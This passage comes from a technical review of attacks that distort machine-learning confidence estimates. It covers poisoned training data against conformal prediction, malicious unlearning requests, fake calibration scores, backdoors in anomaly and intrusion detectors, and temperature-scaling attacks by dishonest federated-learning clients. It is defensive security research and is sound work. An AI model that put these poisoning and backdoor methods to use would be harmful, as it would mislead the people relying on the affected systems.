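In this threat model, the attacker does not know the victim's parameters, training procedure or training examples, and cannot alter inputs after deployment. The attacker does have similar data from the same distribution, and uses it to train a separate model and craft the poison. Li and colleagues trained eight new victim models from scratch on the poisoned data and repeated each experiment ten times. Because a new training run can end at different parameters, they also optimised the poison against the worst case within a small neighbourhood of the estimated parameters. This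 raised the reduction by only 0.01 at a 0.5% budget and 0.02 at 1%.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet

The experiments scored labels in several ways. Homogeneous prediction sets (HPS) use the softmax probability directly, as in the worked example. Adaptive prediction sets (APS) use the model's ranked probabilities, and RAPS adds a penalty meant to keep those sets small. The target coverage was 90%.

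With a 2% budget, the attack shrank the targets' HPS sets by 48%, from an average of 2.0 labels to about 1.04, and their RAPS sets by 54%, from 2.84 labels to about 1.31. The HPS reduction was close to the practical maximum of 50%, which would leave one label per set. Adding random noise to the training images at the same budget reduced set sizes by less than 32%.

A reduction approaching 0.32 would be large for noise, which is not designed to shrink label sets. One possible reason is that Li and colleagues selected targets partly by set size, as their tests on targets with clean sets of two, three and four labels suggest. Inputs with unusually large sets under one model tend to have smaller sets after retraining, even without poison. The noise experiments also involve retraining, so they should include this effect. The part attributable to the crafted poison is then the difference from noise,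 which is at least 0.16 for HPS and 0.22 for RAPS, or about 0.3 and 0.6 labels per set.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the HPS attack on CIFAR-10 would be noticeable. They report high agreement between the clean and poisoned models' predicted labels, and similar coverage, but they plot both without stating values. The theory predicts similar coverage, because the attack leaves the calibration examples clean and the guarantee holds for any model. Similar coverage is weak evidence about the targets, because the guarantee applies only to average coverage. Scholten and Günnemann use a stricter, pointwise standard, under which an attack succeeds if it adds even one class to a given input's prediction set or removes one from it.

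The published results do not report how often two clean models predict the same labels, so they cannot establish strict label preservation. They support the weaker conclusion that the poison changed the targets' prediction sets while most labels stayed the same.

Li and colleagues also ran the attack on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, to enlarge the targets' label sets instead of shrinking them. At budgets from 0.5% to 8%, it enlarged the sets considerably more than random noise did, though this result again appears in a plot without stated values. Sets have much more room to grow than to shrink, because with 200 classes a set of two labels can grow a hundredfold but can lose only half its size.

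The enlarging attack is also the more clearly harmful of the two. The objective rewards correct predictions, so when a shrinking attack works as intended, the target gets a small set that contains the right answer, and a doctor who then skips the case misses no error. Shrinking the sets for inputs that the model gets wrong would be dangerous, and Li and colleagues say that their algorithm can be adapted to remove labels, correct or not. In their main results, they do not measure how many errors would escape review.

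The experiments also use small images and modest networks, such as ResNet-18 and a five-layer network. The attacker targets inputs chosen in advance, so the results don't show that poisoning 2% of the training data could distort confidence across a whole test set.

Full conformal prediction, which uses no separate calibration set, is harder to attack unnoticed because it requires the training examples and new inputs to be exchangeable. Perturbed training images break that condition, so a coverage check might expose the attack. For this case, Li and colleagues consider transfer learning, in which the victim fine-tunes a pre-trained model that the attacker knows.

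### Malicious deletion requests

An attacker can also change confidence by having genuine data removed after training. Privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation let people request the deletion of their data, and machine unlearning is a set of methods for removing an example's influence from a trained model without fully retraining it. *Towards Unveiling Predictive Uncertainty Vulnerabilities* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who poses as an ordinary data provider and chooses which examples to withdraw, without having to submit a false label or an altered image.

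Under the label-frequency model, deletion seems better suited to raising confidence than to lowering it. In the worked example with 90 A examples and 10 B examples, 10 deletions raise confidence in A to 1, but lowering it to about 0.69 takes about 67 deletions, compared with 30 additions.

Qian and colleagues tested both raising and lowering confidence. To lower it, they searched for deletions that minimise the gap between the probability of the predicted label and that of the most probable other label. The loss reaches zero when the two probabilities are equal, so the attacker gains nothing by raising the other label's probability further. As in the conformal attack, this discourages label changes but does not rule them out.

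Qian and colleagues observed that a network tends to be underconfident on inputs that have many close neighbours in its internal features, and overconfident on isolated ones. To make the result look natural, they therefore add a second term to the loss that pulls each target's probabilities towards the average for inputs in dense regions with the same predicted label. They choose which examples to delete by giving each available example a weight between 0 and 1 and aligning the resulting parameter change with the direction that helps the attack, much as Li and colleagues do.

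The main results are for an attack that combines overconfidence and underconfidence to maximize calibration error. The table shows the ECE before and after the attack for several ways of estimating confidence. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks, and Monte Carlo dropout averages repeated runs of one network with different random parts switched off each time. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression recalibrate the scores after training, and isotonic regression uses a flexible increasing curve to do this.

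| Confidence estimate | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.100 → 0.338 | 0.204 → 0.431 | 0.139 → 0.353 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.115 → 0.287 | 0.204 → 0.391 | 0.153 → 0.255 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.117 → 0.313 | 0.199 → 0.363 | 0.229 → 0.291 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.138 → 0.242 | 0.215 → 0.293 | 0.157 → 0.347 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.096 → 0.206 | 0.209 → 0.282 | 0.157 → 0.190 |

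Deleting random examples left the softmax ECE at 0.100 on CIFAR-10 and raised it only to 0.209 on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet-100, random deletion raised it from 0.139 to 0.191, so part of the attack's increase there may not depend on which examples the attacker picked.

These numbers probably do not describe an ordinary test set. Before any attack, the ECE was higher with temperature scaling than with plain softmax on all three datasets, although temperature scaling is meant to lower it. This could happen if Qian and colleagues computed the ECE on the randomly selected targets but tuned the temperature on other data. A small sample would also inflate the ECE. Sampling error cannot explain increases this large, but they are not a reliable measure of the damage to an average user.

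It is less clear how well the method of Qian and colleagues preserved labels. When they compared it with older deletion attacks that aim for wrong labels, they measured only inputs whose predicted labels had not changed. This separates the effect on confidence from the effect on accuracy, but it leaves out every input whose label did change.

The main results use an approximate unlearning method, which updates the parameters with a gradient formula, so some of the damage could come from errors in that formula instead of the missing data. However, Qian and colleagues report that the same deletion requests also disrupted confidence under SISA, which splits the training data into parts and retrains only the affected ones. The requests also worked against models with a different architecture, and they enlarged conformal sets on a dataset of skin-lesion images.

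### The gap in the evidence on softmax scores

There is little direct evidence that poisoned training data can ruin softmax calibration. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to poison a dataset before training, check that the predicted labels stay the same, and report the ECE on an ordinary test set. The study of the conformal attack measured prediction-set sizes on chosen targets. The study of the deletion attack measured the ECE, but that attack acts after training. Largely the same group at Iowa State University carried out both studies. The clean-label attack of Zeng and colleagues also changes only the training data, but it targets confidence on out-of-distribution inputs.

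The closest other work concerns Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian analysis produces a posterior, a probability distribution over a model's parameters $\theta$, and its spread expresses uncertainty. Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025), in *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, consider an attacker who can only delete or copy genuine observations. Giving observation $X_i$ a weight $w_i$ of 0 deletes it, 1 keeps it and 2 duplicates it, so the posterior becomes

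$$\pi_w(\theta \mid X) \propto \pi(\theta) \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi(X_i \mid \theta)^{w_i},$$

where $\pi(\theta)$ is the prior and $\pi(X_i \mid \theta)$ the likelihood of the observation. Suppose an analyst estimates the mean of normally distributed measurements with a known variance and a flat prior. Duplicating every measurement leaves the estimate unchanged but reduces the posterior standard deviation by 29%, even though the data contain no new information. This is overconfidence without a change in the answer. It also takes a copy of the entire dataset, and the attackers in Carreau and colleagues have a limited budget, so they have to choose observations carefully.

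Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas (2026), in *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning*, make that choice easier. In the earlier work, the attacker had to specify a complete target posterior. Now they can name only the quantities that they want to move, such as the mean of one coefficient. The effect of a small change in $w_i$ on the posterior average of any quantity $h(\theta)$ is

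$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[h(\theta)]}{\partial w_i} = \mathrm{Cov}\bigl(h(\theta), \log \pi(X_i \mid \theta)\bigr).$$

The attacker can use posterior samples to estimate this covariance for every observation, then delete or copy the observations that push $h$ in the desired direction. For example, they could aim to keep the mean unchanged and increase the variance, which would be the closest Bayesian counterpart to a label-preserving attack.

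Naveiro and colleagues go further in their main demonstration, flipping a decision by deleting a handful of observations. This shows that a decision can depend heavily on a few genuine data points, but the attacker knows the data, the prior, the likelihood and the decision-maker's utility function. The experiments use regression and hierarchical models, which have far fewer parameters than a deep network. They make a data-only attack on softmax calibration more plausible but do not demonstrate one.

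### Corrupting the calibration data

Conformal prediction uses a calibration dataset as well as a training dataset, and an attacker can corrupt either. Corrupting only the calibration examples changes the cutoff but not the model, so this attack, unlike the training-data attacks, is guaranteed to leave every predicted label unchanged.

The size of the effect follows from the quantile rule. Suppose that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the calibration scores are fake and that the calibration set is large. This is a version of the mixture model that *When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?* (2026) applies to contaminated calibration data. If the attacker reports the lowest possible nonconformity scores, the cutoff falls and the sets shrink. If they report the highest possible scores, the cutoff rises and the sets grow. The true coverage becomes

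$$\frac{1-\alpha-\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon} \ \text{ for shrinking}, \qquad \frac{1-\alpha}{1-\varepsilon} \ \text{ for inflating, while } \varepsilon < \alpha.$$

Once $\varepsilon$ exceeds $\alpha$, the cutoff in the inflating attack is itself a fake score. With a desired coverage of 90%, the formulas give these values:

| Share of fake scores | Coverage after shrinking | Coverage after inflating |
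|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89.5% | 94.7% |
| 20% | 87.5% | 100% |
| 40% | 83.3% | 100% |

Inflating the sets is much easier than shrinking them. An attacker who supplies just over 10% of the scores can push the cutoff to its maximum, which puts every label into every set. An attacker who supplies 20% of the scores to shrink the sets lowers coverage by only 2.5 points.

Experiments in federated learning are consistent with these figures. Participants compute scores on their own calibration data and send summaries to a server, which cannot check them directly. *Certifiably Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction* (Kang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested five classification datasets with 40% of participants malicious and a desired coverage of 90%. When suspicious participants were not filtered out, the shrinking attack lowered coverage to between 80.5% and 83.7%. The inflating attack put all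 ten labels into every prediction set on CIFAR-10 and all 200 on Tiny-ImageNet.

*Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing* (Lari, Arablouei and Werner, 2026) reports similar attacks on regression, where the model predicts a number and conformal prediction surrounds it with an interval. Twenty of the 100 participants were malicious. One task was to predict the temperature, in kelvins, at which a material becomes superconducting. When the server filtered out the fake scores, the intervals averaged 74.3 K wide and contained the true value 90% of the time. Without filtering, the shrinking attack reduced the average width to 69.4 K and the coverage to 87.5%, exactly as the formula predicts. The inflating attack increased the average width to 365 K and the coverage to 100%.

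The malicious participants in Lari and colleagues' experiments also added noise to the model during training, which interfered with the predictions to some degree. The two papers use the names "coverage attack" and "efficiency attack" in opposite senses. A coverage attack shrinks the sets in Kang and colleagues' paper but widens the intervals in Lari and colleagues' later one.

Clean test data can reveal both kinds of attack. With 1,000 clean test examples, the standard error of a coverage estimate near 90% is a little under one percentage point, so a drop to 87.5% would usually be noticeable. Inflation is obvious from the average width, but an operator who checks only that coverage is at least 90% would miss it. Poisoned training data is harder to catch this way if the calibration set is clean, because overall coverage stays at 90% whatever happens to the targets.

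## Experiments on out-of-distribution detection

An out-of-distribution input has no correct label among the model's classes, so accuracy on an ordinary test set does not measure how the model handles it. If an attacker makes a skin-lesion classifier confident about a picture of a shoe, test accuracy does not change. The relevant outcome is whether the system rejects the picture, regardless of which lesion the model predicts. Label preservation therefore applies only to in-distribution inputs, where changed labels might reveal the attack.

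### From a score to a rejection

A detector gives each input $x$ a familiarity score $s(x)$ and accepts it if $s(x) \ge \tau$, where $\tau$ is a threshold the operator picks. The score can be the maximum softmax probability, the largest logit, or a smoothed version of the largest logit called the energy score.

Distance-based detectors use the network's internal features $\phi(x)$ instead of the class probabilities. One version scores an input by the distance from its features to those of the nearest training examples. Another, the Mahalanobis score, fits a normal distribution to the features of each class and measures the distance to the nearest class.

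A deep ensemble averages its networks' predictions, so it can reject an outlier even when each network is confident. In a two-class problem, if two networks each give an outlier a confidence of 0.98 but pick different classes, the average is 0.5 for both classes and the system rejects the input. An attacker therefore has to make the networks confident about the same class.

Poisoned training data can affect a distance-based detector both by changing the features that the network learns and by being included in the stored examples from which the detector measures distance. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), which compares detectors on 56 ImageNet classifiers, describes a set-up phase in which some methods compute statistics on the training set and others tune their settings on held-out data containing both familiar and out-of-distribution inputs. An attacker could tamper with either the training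 set or the held-out data.

### AUROC

Researchers usually measure detection by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input scores higher than a randomly chosen outlier, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and random scores would give 0.5.

Suppose a two-class model gives four familiar inputs confidence scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.55, and three outliers scores of 0.80, 0.60 and 0.52. The inputs at 0.95 and 0.90 score higher than all three outliers, the one at 0.70 scores higher than two, and the one at 0.55 scores higher than one. The familiar input therefore has the higher score in 9 of the 12 pairs of a familiar input and an outlier, so the AUROC is 0.75.

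AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so some attacks leave it unchanged. If an attacker halves this model's temperature, the outliers' scores rise to about 0.94, 0.69 and 0.54. The order and the AUROC stay the same, but at a threshold of 0.65 the system now accepts two outliers instead of one.

AUROC also averages over all outliers. Moving one of $N$ test outliers from the bottom of the ranking to the top lowers the AUROC by at most $1/N$, or 0.001 for a set of 1,000, so an attack on one chosen input can succeed completely and leave both accuracy and AUROC looking normal.

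### Raising confidence by altering the input

The first of two attacks from largely the same research group leaves training alone. Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2022), in *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks*, assumed an attacker who knows the model and can alter the inputs it receives. In general terms, such an attacker looks for a small change $\delta$ that solves

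$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \; \max_{c} \; p(y = c \mid x + \delta),$$

where $\epsilon$ limits how visible the change may be. This is easier than the test-time attack by Galil and El-Yaniv, which needs the true label of every image to decide whether to raise or lower its confidence. Every outlier should be rejected, so here the attacker always pushes confidence up.

The group tested deep ensembles and three other methods, DUQ, DUE and SNGP, using images of letters and house numbers as outliers. DUQ measures an input's distance to a centre for each class. DUE and SNGP put a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows away from the training data, on top of a network's features. All three were developed largely because plain softmax is often confident far from the training data. The attack still produced confident predictions on inputs the models would otherwise have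 rejected. Better uncertainty estimates on untouched outliers therefore do not guarantee resistance to an attacker, though this attacker has to know the model and handle every input.

### Building a confident region around one input

Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *Manipulating Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks via Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning*, carried out the attack during training. The attacker chooses one out-of-distribution input as the target in advance and adds correctly labeled poisoned examples to the training data. Training on these examples creates a false region of high confidence around the target, which the model would otherwise have rejected. The attack does not degrade overall performance or require the attacker to modify the target.

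Feature collision, a technique from earlier clean-label attacks on predicted labels, gives an idea of how this is possible. The attacker starts from an ordinary image $b$ and looks for an altered version $x$ that minimises

$$\|\phi(x) - \phi(t)\|^2 + \beta \, \|x - b\|^2,$$

where $t$ is the target and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term makes the network's features for the poisoned image match those of the target. The second keeps the image looking like $b$, so an honest annotator still gives it the right label.

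Under the label-frequency model, an attacker would probably need few poisoned examples to do this in an empty region. In the earlier worked example, 100 additions raised confidence only from 0.90 to 0.95, because ten examples with the other label were already there. An outlier may have hardly any training examples around it. If an attacker adds a few there with the same label, no nearby examples with other labels offset them, so log loss pushes confidence in that label towards 1. A distance-based score could also fail, since the target now has close neighbours in the training set. Every member of an ensemble trains on the same poison, so the members are more likely to agree on the wrong class.

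The attack is difficult because $\phi$ belongs to a network that does not exist yet. If the developers train from scratch, a poisoned image that matched the target in the attacker's network may be far from the target in the developers' network.

Zeng and colleagues tested the attack on several image datasets and on detection of COVID-19 misinformation, and concluded that state-of-the-art uncertainty methods could be extremely vulnerable. The misinformation case fits this threat model well, because people who plan to spread a false claim know its wording in advance and could post the poisoned data first. The result supports the conclusion that an attacker with access only to the data can make a model accept one chosen outlier, but not that the model becomes worse at rejecting outliers in general, which would take a different attack. Few groups have followed up on this work. In 2025, Qian and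 colleagues cited four earlier security studies of uncertainty estimates, two of which were the attacks just described.

### Wrong labels without an attacker

Mislabelled training data generally weakens out-of-distribution detection, even when the errors are unintentional. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, trained 396 classifiers on clean and mislabelled versions of image datasets and applied 20 detectors to each. Some of the wrong labels came from human annotators or a scrape of shopping websites, and others were synthetic, at the same overall rate. With 9% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, the median AUROC fell by more than 5%.

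The table shows the AUROC on CIFAR-10 for three of the detectors, using the best classifier for each detector and set of labels. "Uniform" means every image was equally likely to get a wrong label.

| Detector | Clean labels | Human errors, 9% | Uniform errors, 9% | Human errors, 40% | Uniform errors, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.913 | 0.852 | 0.824 | 0.825 | 0.801 |
| Maximum logit | 0.913 | 0.848 | 0.816 | 0.835 | 0.800 |
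| Nearest neighbours | 0.936 | 0.901 | 0.901 | 0.863 | 0.841 |

Wrong labels also reduce accuracy, so the drop from the clean column is not an effect that leaves predicted labels unchanged. Comparing different kinds of label error at the same rate comes closer to isolating such an effect. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found no reliable difference in accuracy between uniform and human errors, but most detectors did worse with uniform errors. Checking accuracy alone would therefore not have revealed which model had the weaker detector.

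Their explanation is consistent with the label-frequency model. Human errors cluster on ambiguous images and easily confused classes, so the network can learn to be unsure there and confident elsewhere. Uniform errors lower confidence on all familiar images, which brings their scores closer to those of the outliers. An attacker could weaken detection by spreading wrong labels evenly, without raising any outlier's score. But even 9% is a large poison budget, and none of these labels was chosen to do the most damage.

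Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also found that the maximum softmax probability separates outliers from images that the model classifies correctly, but is no better than chance at separating them from familiar images that the model gets wrong (median AUROC of about 0.5). A low score therefore does not by itself show that an image is unfamiliar. Distance-based detectors were the most robust to wrong labels. When 9% of the labels were human errors, the nearest-neighbour score lost roughly half as much performance as the softmax score.

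Restoring a classifier's accuracy doesn't necessarily restore its ability to detect out-of-distribution inputs. *Tackling the Noisy Elephant in the Room* (2025) reports that training methods designed to withstand wrong labels improve classification but are largely ineffective when applied directly to out-of-distribution detection. These methods correct the probabilities among the known classes, but detection needs features that separate the known classes from everything else. A developer who applied one to a poisoned dataset and saw accuracy recover could wrongly conclude that the damage was gone. *One Model, Many Behaviors* also disputes the assumption that a more accurate classifier is better at detection.

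### Backdoors in detectors

A backdoor extends the attack from one chosen input to any input that carries the trigger, but the attacker must be able to add the trigger to inputs after deployment. The trigger can make an outlier look in-distribution, so the system answers when it should refuse, or make an in-distribution input look like an outlier, so the system refuses a case it could have handled.

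Cheng, Xu and Yuan (2024), in *BadSAD*, built a backdoor of the first kind for DeepSAD, an image anomaly detector. DeepSAD has no classes to predict. It learns features in which normal images lie close to a centre $\mathbf{c}$ and known abnormal ones lie far away, then scores an image by

$$s(x) = \|\phi(x) - \mathbf{c}\|^2$$

and calls it abnormal if the distance exceeds a threshold. There is no label to preserve here, so the nearest equivalent is whether the detector still works on images without the trigger.

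The trigger was a white square in each corner of the image. In each run, one class of a dataset counted as normal and the others as abnormal, and the training set held 4,500 normal images and 500 abnormal ones. The experiment is unusually useful because it compares three levels of access with the same detector:

- With clean-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger to normal images, which keep their correct label.
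- With wrong-label poisoning, the attacker adds it to abnormal images and labels them normal. This adapts BadNets, an early backdoor attack on classifiers.
- With full control, the attacker uses clean-label poison and also changes the training objective.

An attacker with full control can add two terms to the loss. One moves poisoned images closer to normal ones in feature space, and the other groups the poisoned images into one tight cluster and the abnormal images into another. The attacker wants abnormal images to be just far enough from normal ones for the detector to flag them, but close enough for the trigger to move them across the detection threshold.

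The table gives averages over the ten choices of normal class. The first number in each cell is the AUROC on images without the trigger, and the second is the share of triggered abnormal images that the detector accepted as normal.

| Training | MNIST (digits) | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | CIFAR-10 (photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.976, 0% | 0.941, 2% | 0.774, 27% |
| Clean-label poisoning | 0.980, 4% | 0.934, 19% | 0.777, 55% |
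| Wrong-label poisoning | 0.985, 85% | 0.942, 80% | 0.724, 71% |
| Full control | 0.962, 97% | 0.910, 93% | 0.675, 87% |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that poisoning the data is not sufficient to plant the trigger. Their results support this for clean labels on MNIST, but not in general. Wrong-label poisoning also changes only the data, and it got at least 71% of triggered anomalies accepted on every dataset, without lowering AUROC on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. Even clean-label poisoning doubled the acceptance rate on CIFAR-10. Changing the training objective got more triggered anomalies accepted than wrong labels did, but it also lowered AUROC, and both effects held on all three datasets.

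The 87% figure for CIFAR-10 under full control also overstates the trigger's effect. Cheng and colleagues tested the same models with a white square in a different position, which should not activate the backdoor. The detectors accepted on average 4% of these anomalies on MNIST and 6% on Fashion-MNIST, but 46% on CIFAR-10. Part of the 87% therefore comes from the detector accepting more anomalies in general, even without the trigger. The AUROC also fell by about ten points, which an owner who had some clean anomalies to test on could notice.

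Cheng and colleagues also tried two subtler triggers, but the published figures for these are identical in 27 of 30 runs, which suggests a copying error, so the table leaves them out. Their reported AUROC changes with the detector's threshold. A true AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so at least some of these values probably come from accept-or-reject decisions instead of the full ranking. The acceptance rates don't have this problem.

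Clean-label poisoning worked better against a network intrusion detector than in the DeepSAD experiment. The attacker in *PCAP-Backdoor* (2025) adds trigger packets only to the benign traffic of a single device. The trained detector still distinguished attacks from benign traffic when no trigger was present, but it classified attack traffic carrying the trigger as benign. The two experiments used different data and different detectors, so it isn't clear which difference explains the better result.

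Attacks with another purpose can damage out-of-distribution detection as a side effect. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) starts from the idea that classifiers with ordinary backdoors, which aim to change predicted labels, have "blind spots" where they mistake out-of-distribution inputs for in-distribution ones. It uses these blind spots to find backdoored models.

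### Access, reach and the scores tested

The attacks differ in what they demand of the attacker, and wider reach generally costs more access.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Outliers affected | Scores attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues, 2022 | Knowledge of the model and control of each input | Any that the attacker can alter | Deep ensembles, DUQ, DUE, SNGP |
| Zeng and colleagues, 2023 | Some correctly labelled training data | One, chosen in advance | Several uncertainty methods |
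| *PCAP-Backdoor* | Benign traffic from one device, and the trigger later | Any with the trigger | One intrusion detector |
| Cheng and colleagues, wrong labels | Training images and labels, and the trigger later | Any with the trigger | Distance to a centre (DeepSAD) |
| Cheng and colleagues, full control | The whole training run, and the trigger later | Any with the trigger | Distance to a centre (DeepSAD) |

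Humblot-Renaux and colleagues compared 20 detectors, including the maximum logit, energy, Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores, but tested them only against wrong labels, not against poison crafted to defeat them. Distance-based detectors did well in that study, but this is weak evidence that they would resist an attacker. A targeted attack tries to place a training example next to the one outlier that the attacker wants the system to accept, and random mistakes rarely do this.

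## Experiments with dishonest participants in federated learning

An attacker who can only add training data mostly shifts confidence on inputs chosen in advance. Participants in federated learning also control part of the training procedure, so they can shift a shared model's confidence on all kinds of ordinary inputs.

### How federated learning works

Federated learning lets many participants, known as clients, train one model without handing over their data. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, describe its use in Google's Gboard keyboard for next-word prediction, in Apple's Siri for speech recognition and at WeBank for predicting credit risk. In each round, a server sends the current parameters $\theta$ to some of the clients. Each client $k$ trains the model for a few steps on its own data and returns the resulting change, $\Delta_k$. The server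 then computes

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \sum_k w_k \Delta_k,$$

where the weight $w_k$ is client $k$'s share of the data held by the selected clients. This rule is federated averaging. The server sees the changes, but neither the data nor the training procedure behind them. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, list nine industry platforms, of which only two name an explicit defence against malicious updates.

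### Training at one temperature and deploying at another

In the Temperature Scaling Attack of Lee and colleagues, dishonest clients train on their real data with correct labels, but divide the logits by a temperature $T$ before applying softmax. They also multiply their learning rate by $T$. Everyone later uses the shared model at the normal temperature of 1.

Log loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the label frequencies. A network that trains at temperature $T$ has to reach those probabilities after the division by $T$, so its raw logits come out $T$ times as large as they would in normal training. Take a two-class model in which the logit (here, the gap between the two classes' logits) would normally be 2:

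| Training temperature | Logit after training | Confidence at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.98 |

The predicted label is the same in all three rows. A high temperature during training raises confidence, whereas a high temperature applied after training, as in recalibration, lowers it.

The logits only rescale fully if every client trains at $T$. When most clients are honest, the shared model settles where the two groups' pushes cancel. Suppose that a fraction $\pi$ of the training examples in some region have label A, and that a share $a$ of the clients is dishonest. Write $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ for the probability of A at logit $z$. Honest clients push the logit up in proportion to $\pi - \sigma(z)$, and dishonest ones, with their adjusted learning rate, in proportion to $\pi - \sigma(z/T)$. The balance is

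$$\sigma(z) - \pi = \frac{a}{1-a}\,\bigl(\pi - \sigma(z/T)\bigr).$$

For a region where normal training gives a confidence of 0.88, this equation predicts the following:

| Dishonest share | Confidence with $T = 0.2$ | Confidence with $T = 5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 10% | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 25% | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 100% | 0.60 | above 0.999 |

This rough estimate assumes that all clients have the same mix of data and take small steps. It also predicts that a dishonest minority can usually raise confidence by more than they can lower it. Since $\sigma(z/T)$ cannot exceed 1, they can lower it by at most $\frac{a}{1-a}(1-\pi)$, however low they set the temperature.

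### Why accuracy holds up, and a gap in the proof

If $y_c$ is 1 for the recorded label and 0 for every other class, the gradient of the loss at temperature $T$ with respect to the logit of class $c$ is

$$\frac{\partial \ell_T}{\partial z_c} = \frac{1}{T}\bigl(p_c^{(T)} - y_c\bigr),$$

where $p_c^{(T)}$ is the probability after dividing the logits by $T$. The factor $1/T$ makes training steps too small at high temperatures and too large at low ones. Multiplying the learning rate by $T$ removes it. What remains still pushes the recorded class up and all the others down on every example, just as honest training does, so the dishonest clients help to teach the model the same task. They differ from honest clients only in how hard they push on each example.

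*Improving Local Training in Federated Learning via Temperature Scaling* (Lee, Kim and Ko, 2024), an earlier paper from the same group, suggests what happens without the adjustment. All clients trained at an altered temperature with an unchanged learning rate. On CIFAR-10, accuracy after 300 rounds was 37.6% at $T = 4$, 41.3% at $T = 1$ and 44.7% at $T = 0.05$. The paper proposes low temperatures as a harmless way to speed up training, and reports accuracy and loss but not calibration. If the mechanism above is right, a developer who follows this advice and then deploys the model at temperature 1 could unintentionally make it underconfident.

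With the learning rate adjusted, dishonest updates look much like honest ones. After ten training steps on CIFAR-10, the cosine similarity between a dishonest client's update and an honest one was at least 0.90 for every temperature from 0.2 to 5. Training on shifted labels, a common older attack, gave a similarity of 0.31 or less. When Lee and colleagues did not adjust the learning rate, the dishonest updates drifted further from the honest direction over more steps, and the drift was greater at a temperature of 0.2 than at 5.

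Lee and colleagues also offer a convergence proof. Its central step is the claim that the adjusted learning rate $\eta T$ makes a dishonest step nearly equal to an honest one:

$$\eta T \,\nabla \ell_T \approx \eta \,\nabla \ell_1.$$

A standard argument then bounds the average size of the honest loss's gradient over training. The bound has one term that shrinks as the number of rounds grows, one for sampling noise and one for differences between the clients' data, as it would without an attack.

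Multiplying by $T$ removes the factor $1/T$, but the cancellation is only approximate because the gradient still contains $p^{(T)}$ where an honest gradient has $p^{(1)}$. The attack works through this difference. If the two were equal, dishonest clients would be sending honest updates and confidence would not change. In the two-class example, honest clients' gradients average to zero once the logit reaches 2. At that logit, a client training at $T = 2$ computes a probability of 0.73 instead of 0.88, so its rescaled gradient still raises the logit, with an average magnitude of 0.15.

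Lee and colleagues derive the approximation from a bound on the curvature of the loss, which limits how fast a gradient changes but does not determine its value. They also assume that each client's gradient equals, on average, the gradient of its honest loss, which is false for dishonest clients. A correct bound would need another term for their bias. The measured log loss is consistent with this objection. At $T = 5$, it rose from 0.89 to 1.12 on the CIFAR-10 test images and from 2.71 to 4.15 on CIFAR-100, so the attacked models did not end up at the same minimum as honest ones.

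The learning-rate rule has better support than the proof. In *Temperature check*, Agarwala, Pennington and colleagues (2020) derived the same leftover dependence on temperature for ordinary, centralised training and found that the best learning rate for an image classifier on CIFAR-10 grew in proportion to the temperature. The rule is therefore a sensible choice, but the evidence that the attack preserves accuracy comes from the experiments.

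The rule is also less safe at low temperatures. Lee and colleagues' own bound allows curvature to grow as $1/T^2$, so the product of learning rate and curvature, which determines whether training is stable, can grow as $1/T$. At $T = 0.2$, this product may be five times its value for an honest participant.

### Results on three image datasets

Lee and colleagues simulated 50 clients, 13 of them dishonest. In each of 100 rounds, the server picked five clients at random, and each took five training steps on batches of 64 images. The clients held unequal mixes of classes. Lee and colleagues trained a small fully connected network on MNIST, a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, and averaged the results over five random seeds. All values in the table are percentages, and the average confidence is derived from the accuracy and the signed ECE.

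| Dataset | Dishonest clients' temperature | Accuracy | ECE | Signed ECE | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2 | 91.40 | 5.29 | +5.28 | 86.1 |
| MNIST | 1 (no attack) | 91.57 | 3.11 | +3.06 | 88.5 |
| MNIST | 5 | 91.09 | 5.02 | −5.01 | 96.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.2 | 68.27 | 7.72 | +7.72 | 60.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 (no attack) | 68.55 | 1.56 | −0.84 | 69.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 67.63 | 13.46 | −13.43 | 81.1 |
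| CIFAR-100 | 0.2 | 35.41 | 11.62 | −2.93 | 38.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 (no attack) | 36.24 | 15.59 | −15.59 | 51.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5 | 37.57 | 38.19 | −38.18 | 75.8 |

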